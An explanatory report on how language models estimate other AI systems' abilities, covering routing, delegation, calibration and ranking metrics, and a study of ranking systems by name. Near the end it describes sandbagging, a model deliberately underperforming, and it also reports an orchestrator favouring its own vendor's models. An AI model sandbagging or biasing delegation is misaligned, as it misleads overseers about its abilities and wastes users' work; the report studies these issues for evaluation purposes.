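# How accurately language models judge what other AI systems can do

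## What it means for one model to judge another's ability

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to generate new text, and many products now contain several. One model may choose which other model gets a task, accept or reject the result, or grade it for a person who will never read it. These decisions all depend on an estimate of what the other system can do, even when nobody asks for that estimate or expresses it as a number.

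A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming job by itself, editing files and running commands. Partway through, it might reach a subtask that it could hand off to one of three other models, such as writing tests for a function that parses dates. It has to pick one knowing only their names. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets up almost exactly this situation in its blind condition, with a pool of eleven models. The agent sees a list of names, and the model it calls receives only the text of the subtask. Commercial tools come close to this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model Claude can start a helper agent and choose the helper's model by passing one of four short names (sonnet, opus, haiku or fable), according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Each name usually selects whichever release it points to at the time, not a fixed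 version.

In this example, the agent is the *judge model*, the language model that makes the estimate. Each candidate is a *target system*, the AI system whose ability the judge estimates. A *capability estimate* is a stated or implied probability that a target system succeeds at a task, or its expected score on a set of tasks. The target is a system rather than just a model because an estimate can be right for one configuration of a model and wrong for another. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) defines its targets as systems in a given configuration, which includes the reasoning effort and the harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools.

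Judge models serve in several roles. A *router* picks which model handles a whole query. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits up a task and hands parts of it to other agents. *SearchSwarm* (2026) points out that an orchestrator must also judge when to delegate and how much context to pass on. An *overseer* checks another system's work or conduct. For example, Anthropic (2026) had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour.

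### Overall strength, likely failures and single answers

Asking how good a system is combines questions that need different evidence: how strong the system is overall, which tasks it will fail, and whether a particular answer is right.

Let p(s, t) be the probability that system s succeeds at task t. The system's overall strength on a set of tasks is the average of p(s, t) across the set. Predicting its failures requires accurate estimates of the individual values. Once the system has produced an output y, a person deciding whether to use it needs p(s, t, y), the probability that this output is correct. Averaging p(s, t, y) over the outputs that the system might produce gives p(s, t).

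Each average loses information. Two systems can both pass seven of ten coding tasks but fail entirely different ones. A judge that predicts a 70% chance of success on every task gets the overall level right but doesn't help decide which three tasks to send elsewhere. The reverse also happens when a judge correctly ranks the tasks from easiest to hardest for the target but overestimates its chance of success on each by twenty percentage points.

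It is also easy to confuse a task's general difficulty with its difficulty for one system. Shan and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the fraction of a benchmark's questions that a named system answers correctly and to rate how hard each question is for a typical system. Neither estimate shows which questions are easy for most systems but answered wrongly by the named one, perhaps because it handles images badly. A router needs this information to choose between systems of similar overall strength.

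Judging whether a single answer is right can be the easiest of these tasks or the hardest, depending on what was asked. If the coding agent has a good test suite, it can run the returned code and learn most of what it needs without judging the model that wrote it. Without such a check, a good reputation is of limited use, because a system that is right 95% of the time still gives one wrong answer in twenty, and the agent can't tell from that rate which answer is wrong.

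### Before and after the target acts

The coding agent in the example has to choose before any work exists, and later must decide whether to keep the finished tests. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish *in-advance* confidence, which a model states before attempting a task, from *after-the-fact* confidence, which it states once an answer exists. They apply the terms to a model's estimates of its own success, but the distinction also applies to estimates about other systems.

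The distinction between judging before and judging after is less clear on long tasks. In one of their experiments, Barkan and colleagues ask a model to estimate the probability of eventual success after every tool call, so each estimate draws on partly finished work. A judge can also see a target's earlier answers and still be predicting in advance. The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which Shan and colleagues entered, scores predictions made after the judge has seen 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 graded answers from the target, and only predictions about other questions count towards the score. "Before" and "after" therefore refer to the output being judged, regardless of what else the judge has seen.

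A model that reasons at length before replying can solve a short task entirely in its hidden reasoning and only then give its supposedly in-advance estimate of its own success. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero in their short-task experiments. When the target is a different system, the judge still hasn't seen the target's output, and its own attempt is fair evidence of how hard the task is. But the attempt uses compute, and an orchestrator that solves every subtask to decide which system should solve it has already done the work that delegating was supposed to save.

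### Stated estimates and estimates implied by a choice

A judge model can state its estimate ("an 80% chance"), or it can pick a target and leave others to infer what it assumed. This inference is indirect because a choice reflects preferences as well as beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard account of rational choice, in which an agent weights the value of each action's possible outcomes by their probabilities, adds these up, and takes the action with the largest total. The probabilities are the agent's beliefs and the values are its preferences, but an observer sees only the action.

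Suppose a correct result is worth $10, and running the subtask costs $2 on a strong model and $0.50 on a cheap one. An orchestrator that maximises expected value will pick the cheap model whenever the strong model's probability of success is less than 0.15 higher, since 0.15 × $10 equals the $1.50 difference in cost. An orchestrator that picks the cheap model may therefore believe that its success rate is higher, equal, or less than 15 percentage points lower, so the choice alone doesn't show that it considers the cheap model as good as the strong one.

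Designers can remove some of this ambiguity. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building routers, contains a prompt that tells a model to pick whichever candidate will probably give the best response regardless of cost, using only written descriptions, and to output only the chosen names. The choice then implies a ranking, but not how likely the chosen model is to succeed. Its chance might be 90% against a rival's 85%, or 20% against 15%. A bet gives more information about that likelihood. Barkan and colleagues offer a model contracts that pay $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so an agent indifferent to risk should accept exactly when it puts its chances above one half. If the model states 60% and declines, either it dislikes risk or it isn't basing its decision on the stated number.

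Some delegation has little to do with ability. A language model's context window can hold only a limited amount of text, and *SearchSwarm* describes agents handing subtasks to other instances so that only condensed results come back. When an orchestrator delegates to a copy of itself for this reason, that doesn't imply it considers either one more capable.

Yamin and colleagues also propose a way to check a model's stated beliefs against its choices without assuming anything about its preferences. Over many cases, they ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in a separate one. If the decisions help predict the outcome among cases with the same stated probability, the model was acting on information that its stated probability left out. They also require choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Their cases are medical diagnoses, but the same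 logic fits delegation, with "the target completes the subtask" in place of "the patient has the disease". Running the target is still the only way to find out what it will do, because both the stated probability and the belief implied by the model's choices are estimates.

### Weaker, equal and stronger targets

Suppose a judge grades a target by answering each question itself and counting agreement as success. Each question has two possible answers, and the two systems' errors are independent. If the judge is right 90% of the time and the target 60%, they agree on 58% of the questions, since both are right on 54% and both are wrong on 4%. The judge's estimate of the target's accuracy is therefore 58%, close to the true 60%. If the judge is instead right 60% of the time and the target 90%, they still agree on 58% of the questions, so the judge's estimate is 32 points too low.

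In either arrangement, the stronger system is right in six out of seven disagreements. A strong judge is therefore usually right to trust itself over a weak target, but a weak judge that trusts itself over a strong target will reject a lot of correct work. To interpret a single disagreement, the judge already needs some estimate of which system is stronger, which is what the disagreement was supposed to provide.

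When the judge and the target are about equally capable, assuming that their errors are independent can be a mistake. Models of similar ability are often trained on overlapping text with similar methods, and may share blind spots. If two systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is correct about 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and the agreed answer is correct 80% of the time, the same as for either system alone. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between, and a judge has no easy way to tell where.

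A judge facing a stronger target may be unable to produce the answer or follow the argument for it. It may still be able to assess the answer when checking is much easier than solving. A weak model can run a test suite, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof that no available model could have found. Judging is harder without such a check, as with a research plan or a long piece of analysis, because the judge may have only the target's fluency, confidence and reputation to go on.

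Whether a model is judging a stronger or a weaker system also depends on the task. A small model trained heavily on one programming language may be better than another model at that language and worse at everything else.

### What an estimate can rest on

In the blind case, the agent has only the names of the systems and what its training text contained about them, such as announcements, benchmark tables, reviews, and forum complaints. The names can offer hints, since a higher version number suggests a newer model and "mini" suggests a smaller one.

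A judge can also draw on its own experience of the task. If it finds a subtask hard, it may assume that other systems will too, which is reasonable to the extent that difficulty is common to all systems but misleading where the target has different strengths. If the judge can see the target's answers, they give some evidence of how well the target is doing the current task and how well it might do the next one. The target may also state its own limits. In *LLMRouter*, the prompt for a model that receives a sub-question invites it to say clearly if it cannot help.

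Labels and descriptions are easy to supply, but their weakness is that someone has to write them. Anthropic notes that Claude decides when to delegate from the short description attached to each helper agent. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that lets agents from different makers work together, each agent publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable file declaring what it can do. The publisher can sign the card cryptographically. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) stresses that the signature helps to establish who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the agent has the abilities the card claims.

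Past results are harder to fake, but there are few of them. Gao and colleagues build one version of their profile cards from each model's record on a separate set of tasks. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 shows nine passes in eleven attempts at following a domain's policies, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 95%. People who have seen a colleague write good Python on one project expect good Python on the next, but *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats how much trust should transfer between tasks as an open question when the colleague is an AI agent. A new agent has no record at all, which engineers call the cold-start problem.

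### Training cutoff

A model's training data contains little or nothing from after a date called its *training cutoff*, so the model learns little from it about systems released later. Developers then spend months on further training and testing before release, while other companies keep releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 has a training cutoff of June 2026, according to Shan and colleagues, and Anthropic released it in September. In October the company released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model built partly for work as a subagent. Opus 5.5 may well have to decide which tasks to give Haiku 5.5, which was released four months after Opus 5.5's training cutoff.

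Training data also has little about systems released shortly before the cutoff, because most writing about a product appears after its launch. Microsoft (2026) describes this effect in coding agents, which keep using an obsolete software tool with ten years of tutorials instead of a replacement with six months' worth. The same should hold for AI systems, though their lifetimes are far shorter. A judge's training data will contain the most about older models, which are usually weaker, and the least about its contemporaries and successors.

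A model's knowledge rarely stops at a single date. Anthropic's *Models overview* has given two dates for each model, a training data cutoff and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. In one version of the table, these dates were five months apart for two of the three models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff may cover only the main phase of training, and that user feedback added later may give the model a little knowledge from after that date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) locates cutoffs by asking models about dated news events and looking for sudden drops in accuracy. Some models show more than one drop, perhaps one for each stage of training.

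A judge also cannot reliably report how old its information is. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its knowledge cutoff, it answered November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer gives. An operator can get around the problem by putting current descriptions or results into the prompt, or by letting the judge search the web. But searching helps only if the judge does it, and Pęzik and colleagues caution that models with search tools may not recognise that a question depends on the date.

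## How the accuracy of a capability estimate is measured

An evaluator checks a judge model's estimate by running the target model and comparing its results with the estimate. For each task, the evaluator needs the probability of success that the judge stated and a record of whether the target succeeded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply what is needed to check a model's confidence in its own answers. Developers rarely use this information. In the public reports on nine recent model releases, they found no measure of calibration.

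### Scoring estimates task by task

Suppose a target attempts ten coding tasks and passes six. Before it starts, three judges give the invented estimates in this table.

| | Outcome | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1–4 | passed | 95% | 60% | 80% |
| Tasks 5–6 | passed | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Task 7 | failed | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Tasks 8–10 | failed | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| Brier score | | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
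| Calibration error | | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whether the target succeeds or fails. Judge A scores worse because it gives an 85% chance of success to four tasks that the target fails, and each of these adds 0.85² ≈ 0.72 to the sum.

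*Calibration error* measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed success rates. The evaluator sorts the estimates into bins of similar size, finds the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of estimates in it:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in b − average estimate in b|

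With ten equal bins, Judge A's error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. With five, all its estimates fall into the same bin and the error drops to 0.31, although the estimates are unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins, and that a forecaster can push the error towards zero by stating the overall success rate every time, as Judge B does.

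*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Judge C ranks 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 wrong, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

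Judge A ranks the tasks perfectly but is badly calibrated. Someone with a record of its earlier estimates for this target could learn to read 95% as "will pass" and 85% as "will fail", which would give them a perfect forecast. Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every task 60%, so no correction to its estimates can identify the four tasks to send elsewhere. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example of a constant 60% to show that calibration doesn't imply discrimination.

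The Brier score combines the two properties. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise their own errors, notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the target, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every judge, which is also Judge B's Brier score. Resolution measures how well a judge separates tasks into groups with different success rates. Judge C's two groups succeed 80% and 40% of the time, each 20 points from the overall 60%, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Judge A has the maximum resolution, 0.24, but also a calibration penalty of 0.29. Judge A therefore has the worst Brier score, and an evaluator who reports only that score hides that Judge A's estimates contain the most information about which tasks will fail.

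A simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.71 are poor at filtering out wrong answers without also losing many correct ones. The simulated model answers a quarter of its questions wrongly, and its confidence is well calibrated. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it has to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The simulation concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, but the arithmetic is the same for an overseer that accepts or rejects another system's work.

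Pooling results from several targets can inflate AUROC. Suppose a strong target passes nine of ten tasks, a weak one passes three of ten, and a judge estimates a 90% chance of success on every task for the strong target and 30% for the weak one. The judge's AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.81, but it is 0.5 within each target because the estimates don't distinguish the tasks that target passes from those it fails. The within-target figure is the relevant one for routing tasks between two systems of similar strength.

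### One run or many

Language models sample their output, so a target may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that scoring an estimate against a single answer instead of the true success rate raises the expected Brier score by the average variance of the outcome. For a task with success rate p, that variance is p(1 − p). If a target passes a task 70% of the time and the judge estimates 70%, the estimate is exactly right, but its expected Brier score on one run is 0.21.

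Brier scores for different targets are hard to compare because a target whose results vary between attempts at the same task raises the lowest expected score that any advance forecast can achieve. The effect is considerable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues estimated the model Qwen3-8B's success rate on each problem from whether a single answer was correct. The mean squared error was 0.054, equivalent to a typical error of 23 percentage points.

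Repeated runs would reduce this noise, but they are expensive on long agent tasks. In *DecisionBench*, Gao and colleagues ran each combination of agent, benchmark and condition only once. A judge that has already seen the output should be scored against that single outcome, because it is judging whether that particular output is correct.

### Scoring estimates of overall accuracy

Some judges give a single number per target, such as the share of a benchmark's questions that it will answer correctly. The usual score is *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the estimate q and the measured accuracy a:

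Mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |qᵢ − aᵢ|

*Pairwise ordering accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the system with the higher actual score. It depends only on the order of the estimates, not their distance from the actual scores. Random guessing gives 50%.

A judge can have a smaller mean absolute error than another and still rank systems less accurately. Suppose three systems score 80%, 60% and 50%. Judge D estimates 60%, 40% and 30%, which is 20 points too low each time, but it orders all three pairs correctly. Judge E estimates 63%, 64% and 62%. Its mean absolute error is 11 points, but it ranks the system that scored 60% above the one that scored 80%, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong.

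Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, had models predict published benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tasks. Two of their judges, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, were four to five points apart in mean absolute error but nearly 20 percentage points apart in pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly. Each pair was two parts of one benchmark attempted by the same system, so pairwise accuracy here reflects knowledge of which tasks are harder. Shan and colleagues also report pairwise accuracy, but they pair two systems on the same benchmark, so their figure reflects knowledge of which system is stronger.

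Counting pairs also makes the sample look larger than it is. Twenty-five systems make 300 pairs, but a bad estimate for one system can make 24 of them wrong. Benchmarks with many systems contribute far more pairs than benchmarks with few, and the ordering accuracies that Shan and colleagues report fall by about five points if each benchmark counts equally.

### How many answers an estimate is worth

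An error of ten points is hard to interpret by itself, so Shan and colleagues compare a judge's error with the error an evaluator would make by testing the target directly. If the target gets k of n randomly chosen questions right, a simple estimate of its accuracy is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate starts at one half and moves towards the observed success rate as answers come in. A judge's estimate is worth n* answers, where n* is the smallest n at which the simple estimate's expected squared error is no larger than the judge's.

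For a true accuracy a, the expected squared error of the simple estimate works out as

[n·a(1 − a) + (1 − 2a)²] / (n + 2)²

If a system's true accuracy is 0.8 and a judge estimates 0.7, the judge's squared error is 0.01. The simple estimate's expected squared error is 0.0102 after 14 answers and 0.0096 after 15, so the judge's estimate is worth 15 answers. An estimate of 0.75, which is half as far off, would be worth 63 answers.

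The scale gives odd results when a system's true accuracy is near one half. A judge that estimates 0.6 for a system with a true accuracy of 0.5 also has a squared error of 0.01, but its estimate is worth zero answers because the simple estimate starts at 0.5. Shan and colleagues therefore average both errors over a set of systems and benchmarks before comparing them. The result is still imprecise. On one set, the estimates are worth four answers, with a 90% interval from zero to ten.

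An estimate is more useful when it comes early, so the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition gives half the weight in its score to predictions made after 0, 1 and 3 graded answers. A good starting estimate matters most at those points, because the target's answers soon make it redundant.

### The share of differences known in advance

Shan and colleagues also ask how much of the variation between systems on a benchmark a judge can account for before anyone tests them:

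K = 1 − Var(e) / (r·Var(a))

Here a stands for the systems' measured accuracies and e for the judge's errors after subtracting their mean. The factor r, the reliability of the measurements, is needed because two equally able systems will score differently on a finite set of questions. An evaluator estimates r by splitting the questions in half and checking how closely the systems' scores on the two halves agree. If r is 0.9, real differences between the systems account for 90% of the variance in the scores and chance accounts for the rest.

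Judge D's estimates were 20 points too low for every system. Subtracting the mean error leaves no error, so K = 1. Judge E's errors were −17, +4 and +12 points, which vary almost as much as the systems do, and if r = 1, K is only 0.04. K is negative when a judge's errors vary more than the systems do.

K ignores whether a judge's estimates are too high or too low overall, so it suits someone choosing among several systems. It is the wrong measure for someone deciding whether any of them is good enough to use, because Judge D's estimate of 60% could lead that person to reject a system that scores 80%.

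K is also stricter than a squared correlation, which Shan and colleagues use for some of their other comparisons. Estimates of 62%, 60% and 59% for the three systems would correlate perfectly with the true scores, because the gaps between the estimates are in the right proportions. But those gaps are a tenth of their true size, so K would be 0.19.

### Scoring choices

A router or orchestrator often gives no probability, so an evaluator has to score what it picks. *Regret* is the reward lost by a choice compared with the best available one. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, set the reward of using a model on a task to its score minus a tenth of its cost in dollars:

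Regret on task i = (highest reward of any model on i) − (reward of the chosen model on i)

Suppose a $0.50 model and a $2 model both pass a task, earning rewards of 0.95 and 0.80. Picking the $2 model has a regret of 0.15, even though it completes the task. If only the $2 model passes, the $0.50 model's reward is −0.05, so picking it has a regret of 0.80 − (−0.05) = 0.85. Cumulative regret is the sum of these losses over a series of tasks.

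To calculate regret, the evaluator needs the result of every model on every task. Zhou and colleagues collected about 10,000 tasks with results from eight models. Some of the measured regret is bad luck that no estimate could have avoided, because the best choice for each task is identified only after the results are known. If eight models each have an independent 50% chance of passing a task, at least one passes 99.6% of the time. In a table with one run per model, the best choice would then almost never fail, even though no router could expect to do better than 50%.

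Gao and colleagues use a measure that takes fewer resources, *fidelity*, which is the share of delegations that go to the best-suited peer. For each delegation, fixed rules label the main skill the orchestrator was using before it delegated, such as multi-step reasoning or numerical computation. The evaluator then ranks the other models by their past pass rates on that skill. Fidelity@1 is the share of delegations that go to the top-ranked model, and fidelity@3 is the share that go to one of the top three. With ten peers available, random picks would give a fidelity@1 of roughly 10%.

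Fidelity@1 gives an orchestrator no credit for picking a peer with an 81% pass rate over one with 82%, even though the two differ by only one percentage point. The ranking of peers may also be wrong, since some pass rates are based on about a dozen attempts. Fidelity also covers only the delegations that took place. In *DecisionBench*, orchestrators delegated 339 times when they had only peers' names and 122 times when they could look up profiles but had none in the prompt. A difference in fidelity between these conditions could partly reflect which subtasks the orchestrators chose to delegate.

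### What else a choice reflects

An orchestrator may estimate capabilities accurately and still choose poorly, because it is saving money or favours familiar names. To check for favouritism, Gao and colleagues compare how often an orchestrator picks models from its own vendor with the rate expected by chance, which is (k − 1)/(N − 1) for a vendor with k of the N models. A vendor with three models out of eleven has a chance rate of 20%. GPT-5.5 picked models from its own vendor at 3.65 times the chance rate, though over only 52 delegations. Such a result proves bias only if better peers were available for those subtasks, so the comparison needs to be read alongside fidelity or regret.

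Instructions can outweigh every other influence on whether an agent delegates. In one *DecisionBench* benchmark, agents serve airline and retail customers under a written policy. They delegated 89 times in 7,260 task runs, regardless of what they could find out about their peers, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to the agents following the policy. The low rate is therefore almost useless for measuring how capable the agents thought the other models were.

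A model's choices also depend on its attitude to risk. When Barkan and colleagues offered models paid contracts, nearly all of each model's decisions fitted a rule of accepting whenever its stated chance of success was above some threshold. But as results came in between the first contract and the ninth, many large models became much less likely to accept, though they lowered their stated chances only a little. An evaluator who had seen only the decisions would have inferred a much bigger change of belief. Evaluators who test models through their choices should therefore also ask for a probability, in a separate conversation, and should either hold prices equal or state exactly how much a success is worth.

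### Designing a sound test

With only one judge, an evaluator can't tell whether low ratings come from a harsh judge or a weak target. Having every judge rate every target solves this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models, each of which chose sets of plot and style elements for a story and then rated all ten models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of its own sets and of the others' sets, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's sets among the best, so the gap seems to reflect quality more than favouritism. Comparing the judges also showed that two of them gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. Because there is no correct set of story elements, the design measures bias rather than accuracy.

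For capability estimates, the grid should include targets that are weaker than, equal to and stronger than each judge. Relative strength depends on the task, so the evaluator has to run the judges on the same tasks as the targets. *DecisionBench* comes close to this design because each of its eleven models acts as orchestrator and is also available as a peer, but it records choices rather than probabilities. Shan and colleagues compare several judges on many targets but don't separate targets stronger than the judge from weaker ones. Park and colleagues predict scores for only two targets, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

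Some targets should be newer than the judge's training cutoff, and web search should be off, so that the judge can't recall or look up their results. Using new tasks isn't enough if the systems are old. Park and colleagues test on papers published after the cutoff, but these papers report results for older models that the judge's training data may cover extensively. Shan and colleagues do test newer systems. Accuracy could fall on these systems because they are closer together in ability rather than because the judge lacks information about them. To control for this, Shan and colleagues also fit a statistical formula that uses no language model and predicts scores from the release date, the provider and features of the name, such as the version number or "mini". The formula's ordering accuracy fell by about as much as the judge's.

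Shan and colleagues hide the target's name to show how much an estimate made in advance depends on it. Swapping names adds little to such a test because the judge has almost nothing else to go on. It is more informative once the judge can see an answer, because the judge then has evidence that can contradict the false name. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) compares true, false and missing names, and finds that the label "Claude" raised scores regardless of which model wrote the text. Chae and colleagues used only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", which keeps the reputation of particular models out of the comparison.

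A judge should also estimate the same target's performance on the same tasks before and after seeing the output. None of the studies discussed here collects probabilities about a different system at both points. Barkan and colleagues come closest, with estimates after every tool call and again after submission, but their models judged their own work. To test judgments of another system, an evaluator could ask for an estimate after showing the judge the task, then the partial record, then the result. Using a new conversation each time would keep earlier estimates from anchoring later ones.

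### Baselines

A score means little without a baseline, the score of a simpler method on the same data. Weather forecasters express this comparison as *skill*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the baseline's. Judge C has a skill of 0.20 against a baseline that always predicts 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Its skill is 0.17 against a baseline that always predicts 60%, which scores 0.24. The second baseline is harder to beat, but it uses the target's actual success rate, which nobody knows in advance.

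Park and colleagues set a similarly demanding baseline, the average of all the scores that their judges had to predict. On the 2025 papers, it had a mean absolute error of 23.0 points, compared with 14.8 for GPT-5. A baseline can also be weaker than it looks. Shan and colleagues predicted a system's accuracy from its results on other benchmarks, but on one set of cases this did no better than always predicting 50%, presumably because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty.

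When the task is to order systems, release date should be included as a baseline, because the newer system is better more often than not and ordering by date requires no knowledge of any particular model. The formula based on names and dates is a tougher baseline of the same kind. Published scores on other benchmarks show how well an operator could do by looking the systems up, and Shan and colleagues found that these scores ordered recent systems better than the language models did. A judge that beats the release date but not the published scores does know something about the systems, but an operator who can look up the scores may not need it.

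### When the target's score is too low

These measures all treat the target's results as the truth, but results can understate what the target can do. Unclear instructions, missing tools or a tight limit on steps will all lower them. To save money, Zhou and colleagues stopped their agents after 40 steps on long programming tasks, where the standard limit is 250. They say this doesn't affect the comparison between routers. It could still penalise models that work in many small steps, and a judge that correctly predicted that one of them would finish in 100 steps would look overconfident. The judge needs to be given the limit, along with the target's reasoning effort and software.

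A target may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model aiming for a particular low score has to predict which questions it can solve. If it is overconfident, it will fail some questions it expected to solve and score lower than it intended. They expect such shortfalls to be large enough to detect in current models, but better self-knowledge would remove this sign of sandbagging.

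A prediction of what a system will do under fixed settings requires a different test from a prediction of what it could do at its best. To test a prediction of best performance, the evaluator has to try several combinations of prompts, tools and step limits, pick the most successful one, and run it again on new tasks. The second run is needed because the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck.

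## Ranking AI systems by name before seeing their answers

While preparing their entry for the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at the 2026 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Shan and colleagues tested how well language models, acting as judges, could rank AI systems by name alone. The models ranked familiar systems fairly well, but newer ones much less well.

### The competition and the prompt

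*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a page by the organisers, AIMS, describes a competition to write programs that predict whether an AI system will answer each question of a benchmark correctly, without running the system. Each program receives the system's name, provider, release date, harness and reasoning effort, along with the text of each question, but an anonymous code replaces the benchmark's name. The program may call approved language models but can't search the web. It can uncover graded results only from a random half of each benchmark's questions, and the organisers score its predictions on the other half.

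Shan and colleagues use Claude Opus 5.5 to make a starting estimate of the fraction of the benchmark's questions the system will answer correctly, before the program has uncovered any results. The prompt contains the details of the system and up to eight sample questions without their reference answers. For comparison, it also contains eight calibration examples, each with some questions from a public benchmark, a system, and that system's measured accuracy.

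A *case* is one system on one benchmark. The first test set has 277 cases from 24 of the competition's public benchmarks and excludes the eight benchmarks that supplied the calibration examples. Shan and colleagues had used most of the 24 while developing their method. The second set has 400 cases from 44 benchmarks that they downloaded only after submitting their final program. A later run expanded the second set to 757 cases on 49 benchmarks, and some analyses use all 757.

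### How accurate the estimates are

The errors here are root mean squared errors, the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the system's measured accuracy.

| | 277 competition cases | 400 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error of always guessing 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Error of Claude's estimate | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Graded answers the estimate is worth | 4 | 8 |

Guessing 50% does worse on the new cases because the systems' accuracies there are further from 50%, so an informed estimate can improve on it more. Claude's squared error is about a quarter lower than that of guessing 50% on the first set and nearly three quarters lower on the second. Tuning on the development benchmarks can't explain the second result.

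On a sample of 71 cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about as well as the larger Opus 5.5, with an error of 0.142 compared with 0.141. Haiku 5.5, which is smaller than both, had an error of 0.185.

On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the estimates explain 50 to 89% of the true differences between systems within each benchmark. This measure doesn't reflect whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. Shan and colleagues chose it and the threshold of 25 systems after seeing their first results, so they don't use the measure to rank the benchmarks. All the systems and benchmarks are older than Claude's training cutoff of June 2026, so its training data may have included their scores.

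Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon are about equally good at ordering systems. On 357 of the new cases, where every system is older than all three models' training cutoffs, each model ordered 77 to 80% of 4,181 pairs correctly. Always picking the newer system gets 64%. If each benchmark counts equally, the models get 71 to 75% and picking the newer system gets 63%.

### What the name contributes

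Claude ranks AI systems almost as accurately from their names alone as from full descriptions. In a test on 666 cases, it ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when the name was the only detail it had about the system, and 82.0% with the full description. It saw the same five sample questions both times. The other details may add little because a familiar name already implies the provider and the approximate release date.

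Removing the name, provider and release date raised the error on the 71-case sample from 0.141 to 0.211, close to the 0.217 from always guessing 50%. The sample questions alone therefore did little to help Claude predict the score.

Shan and colleagues used other systems' scores to fit a formula based on the provider, the release date and clues in the name, such as the version number. The formula ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly, about 7 points fewer than Claude with only the name (90% interval 6 to 13), even though Claude's prompt mostly lacked those scores. Claude therefore either has information about particular systems or uses the clues much better than the formula does.

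Shan and colleagues tested whether Claude's estimates reflect more than a general impression of how good each system is. They described each system by two general factors fitted to its scores on other benchmarks, and used these to predict its accuracy on the target benchmark. Adding Claude's estimate removed 42% of the remaining squared error, which suggests that the estimates also contain some information about which systems suit which benchmarks. But the two factors explained only 22% of the differences between systems, because the data were sparse, so part of the improvement may have come from Claude's estimates measuring general strength better than the factors did. With factors fitted to a public score table from the research group Epoch AI, they explained 39%, and Claude's estimates still removed 32% of the remaining error.

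Claude is much worse at judging which questions are hard than which systems are strong. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates of the systems' ability explain 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explain only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. The fifth benchmark, which tests factual recall, is the exception.

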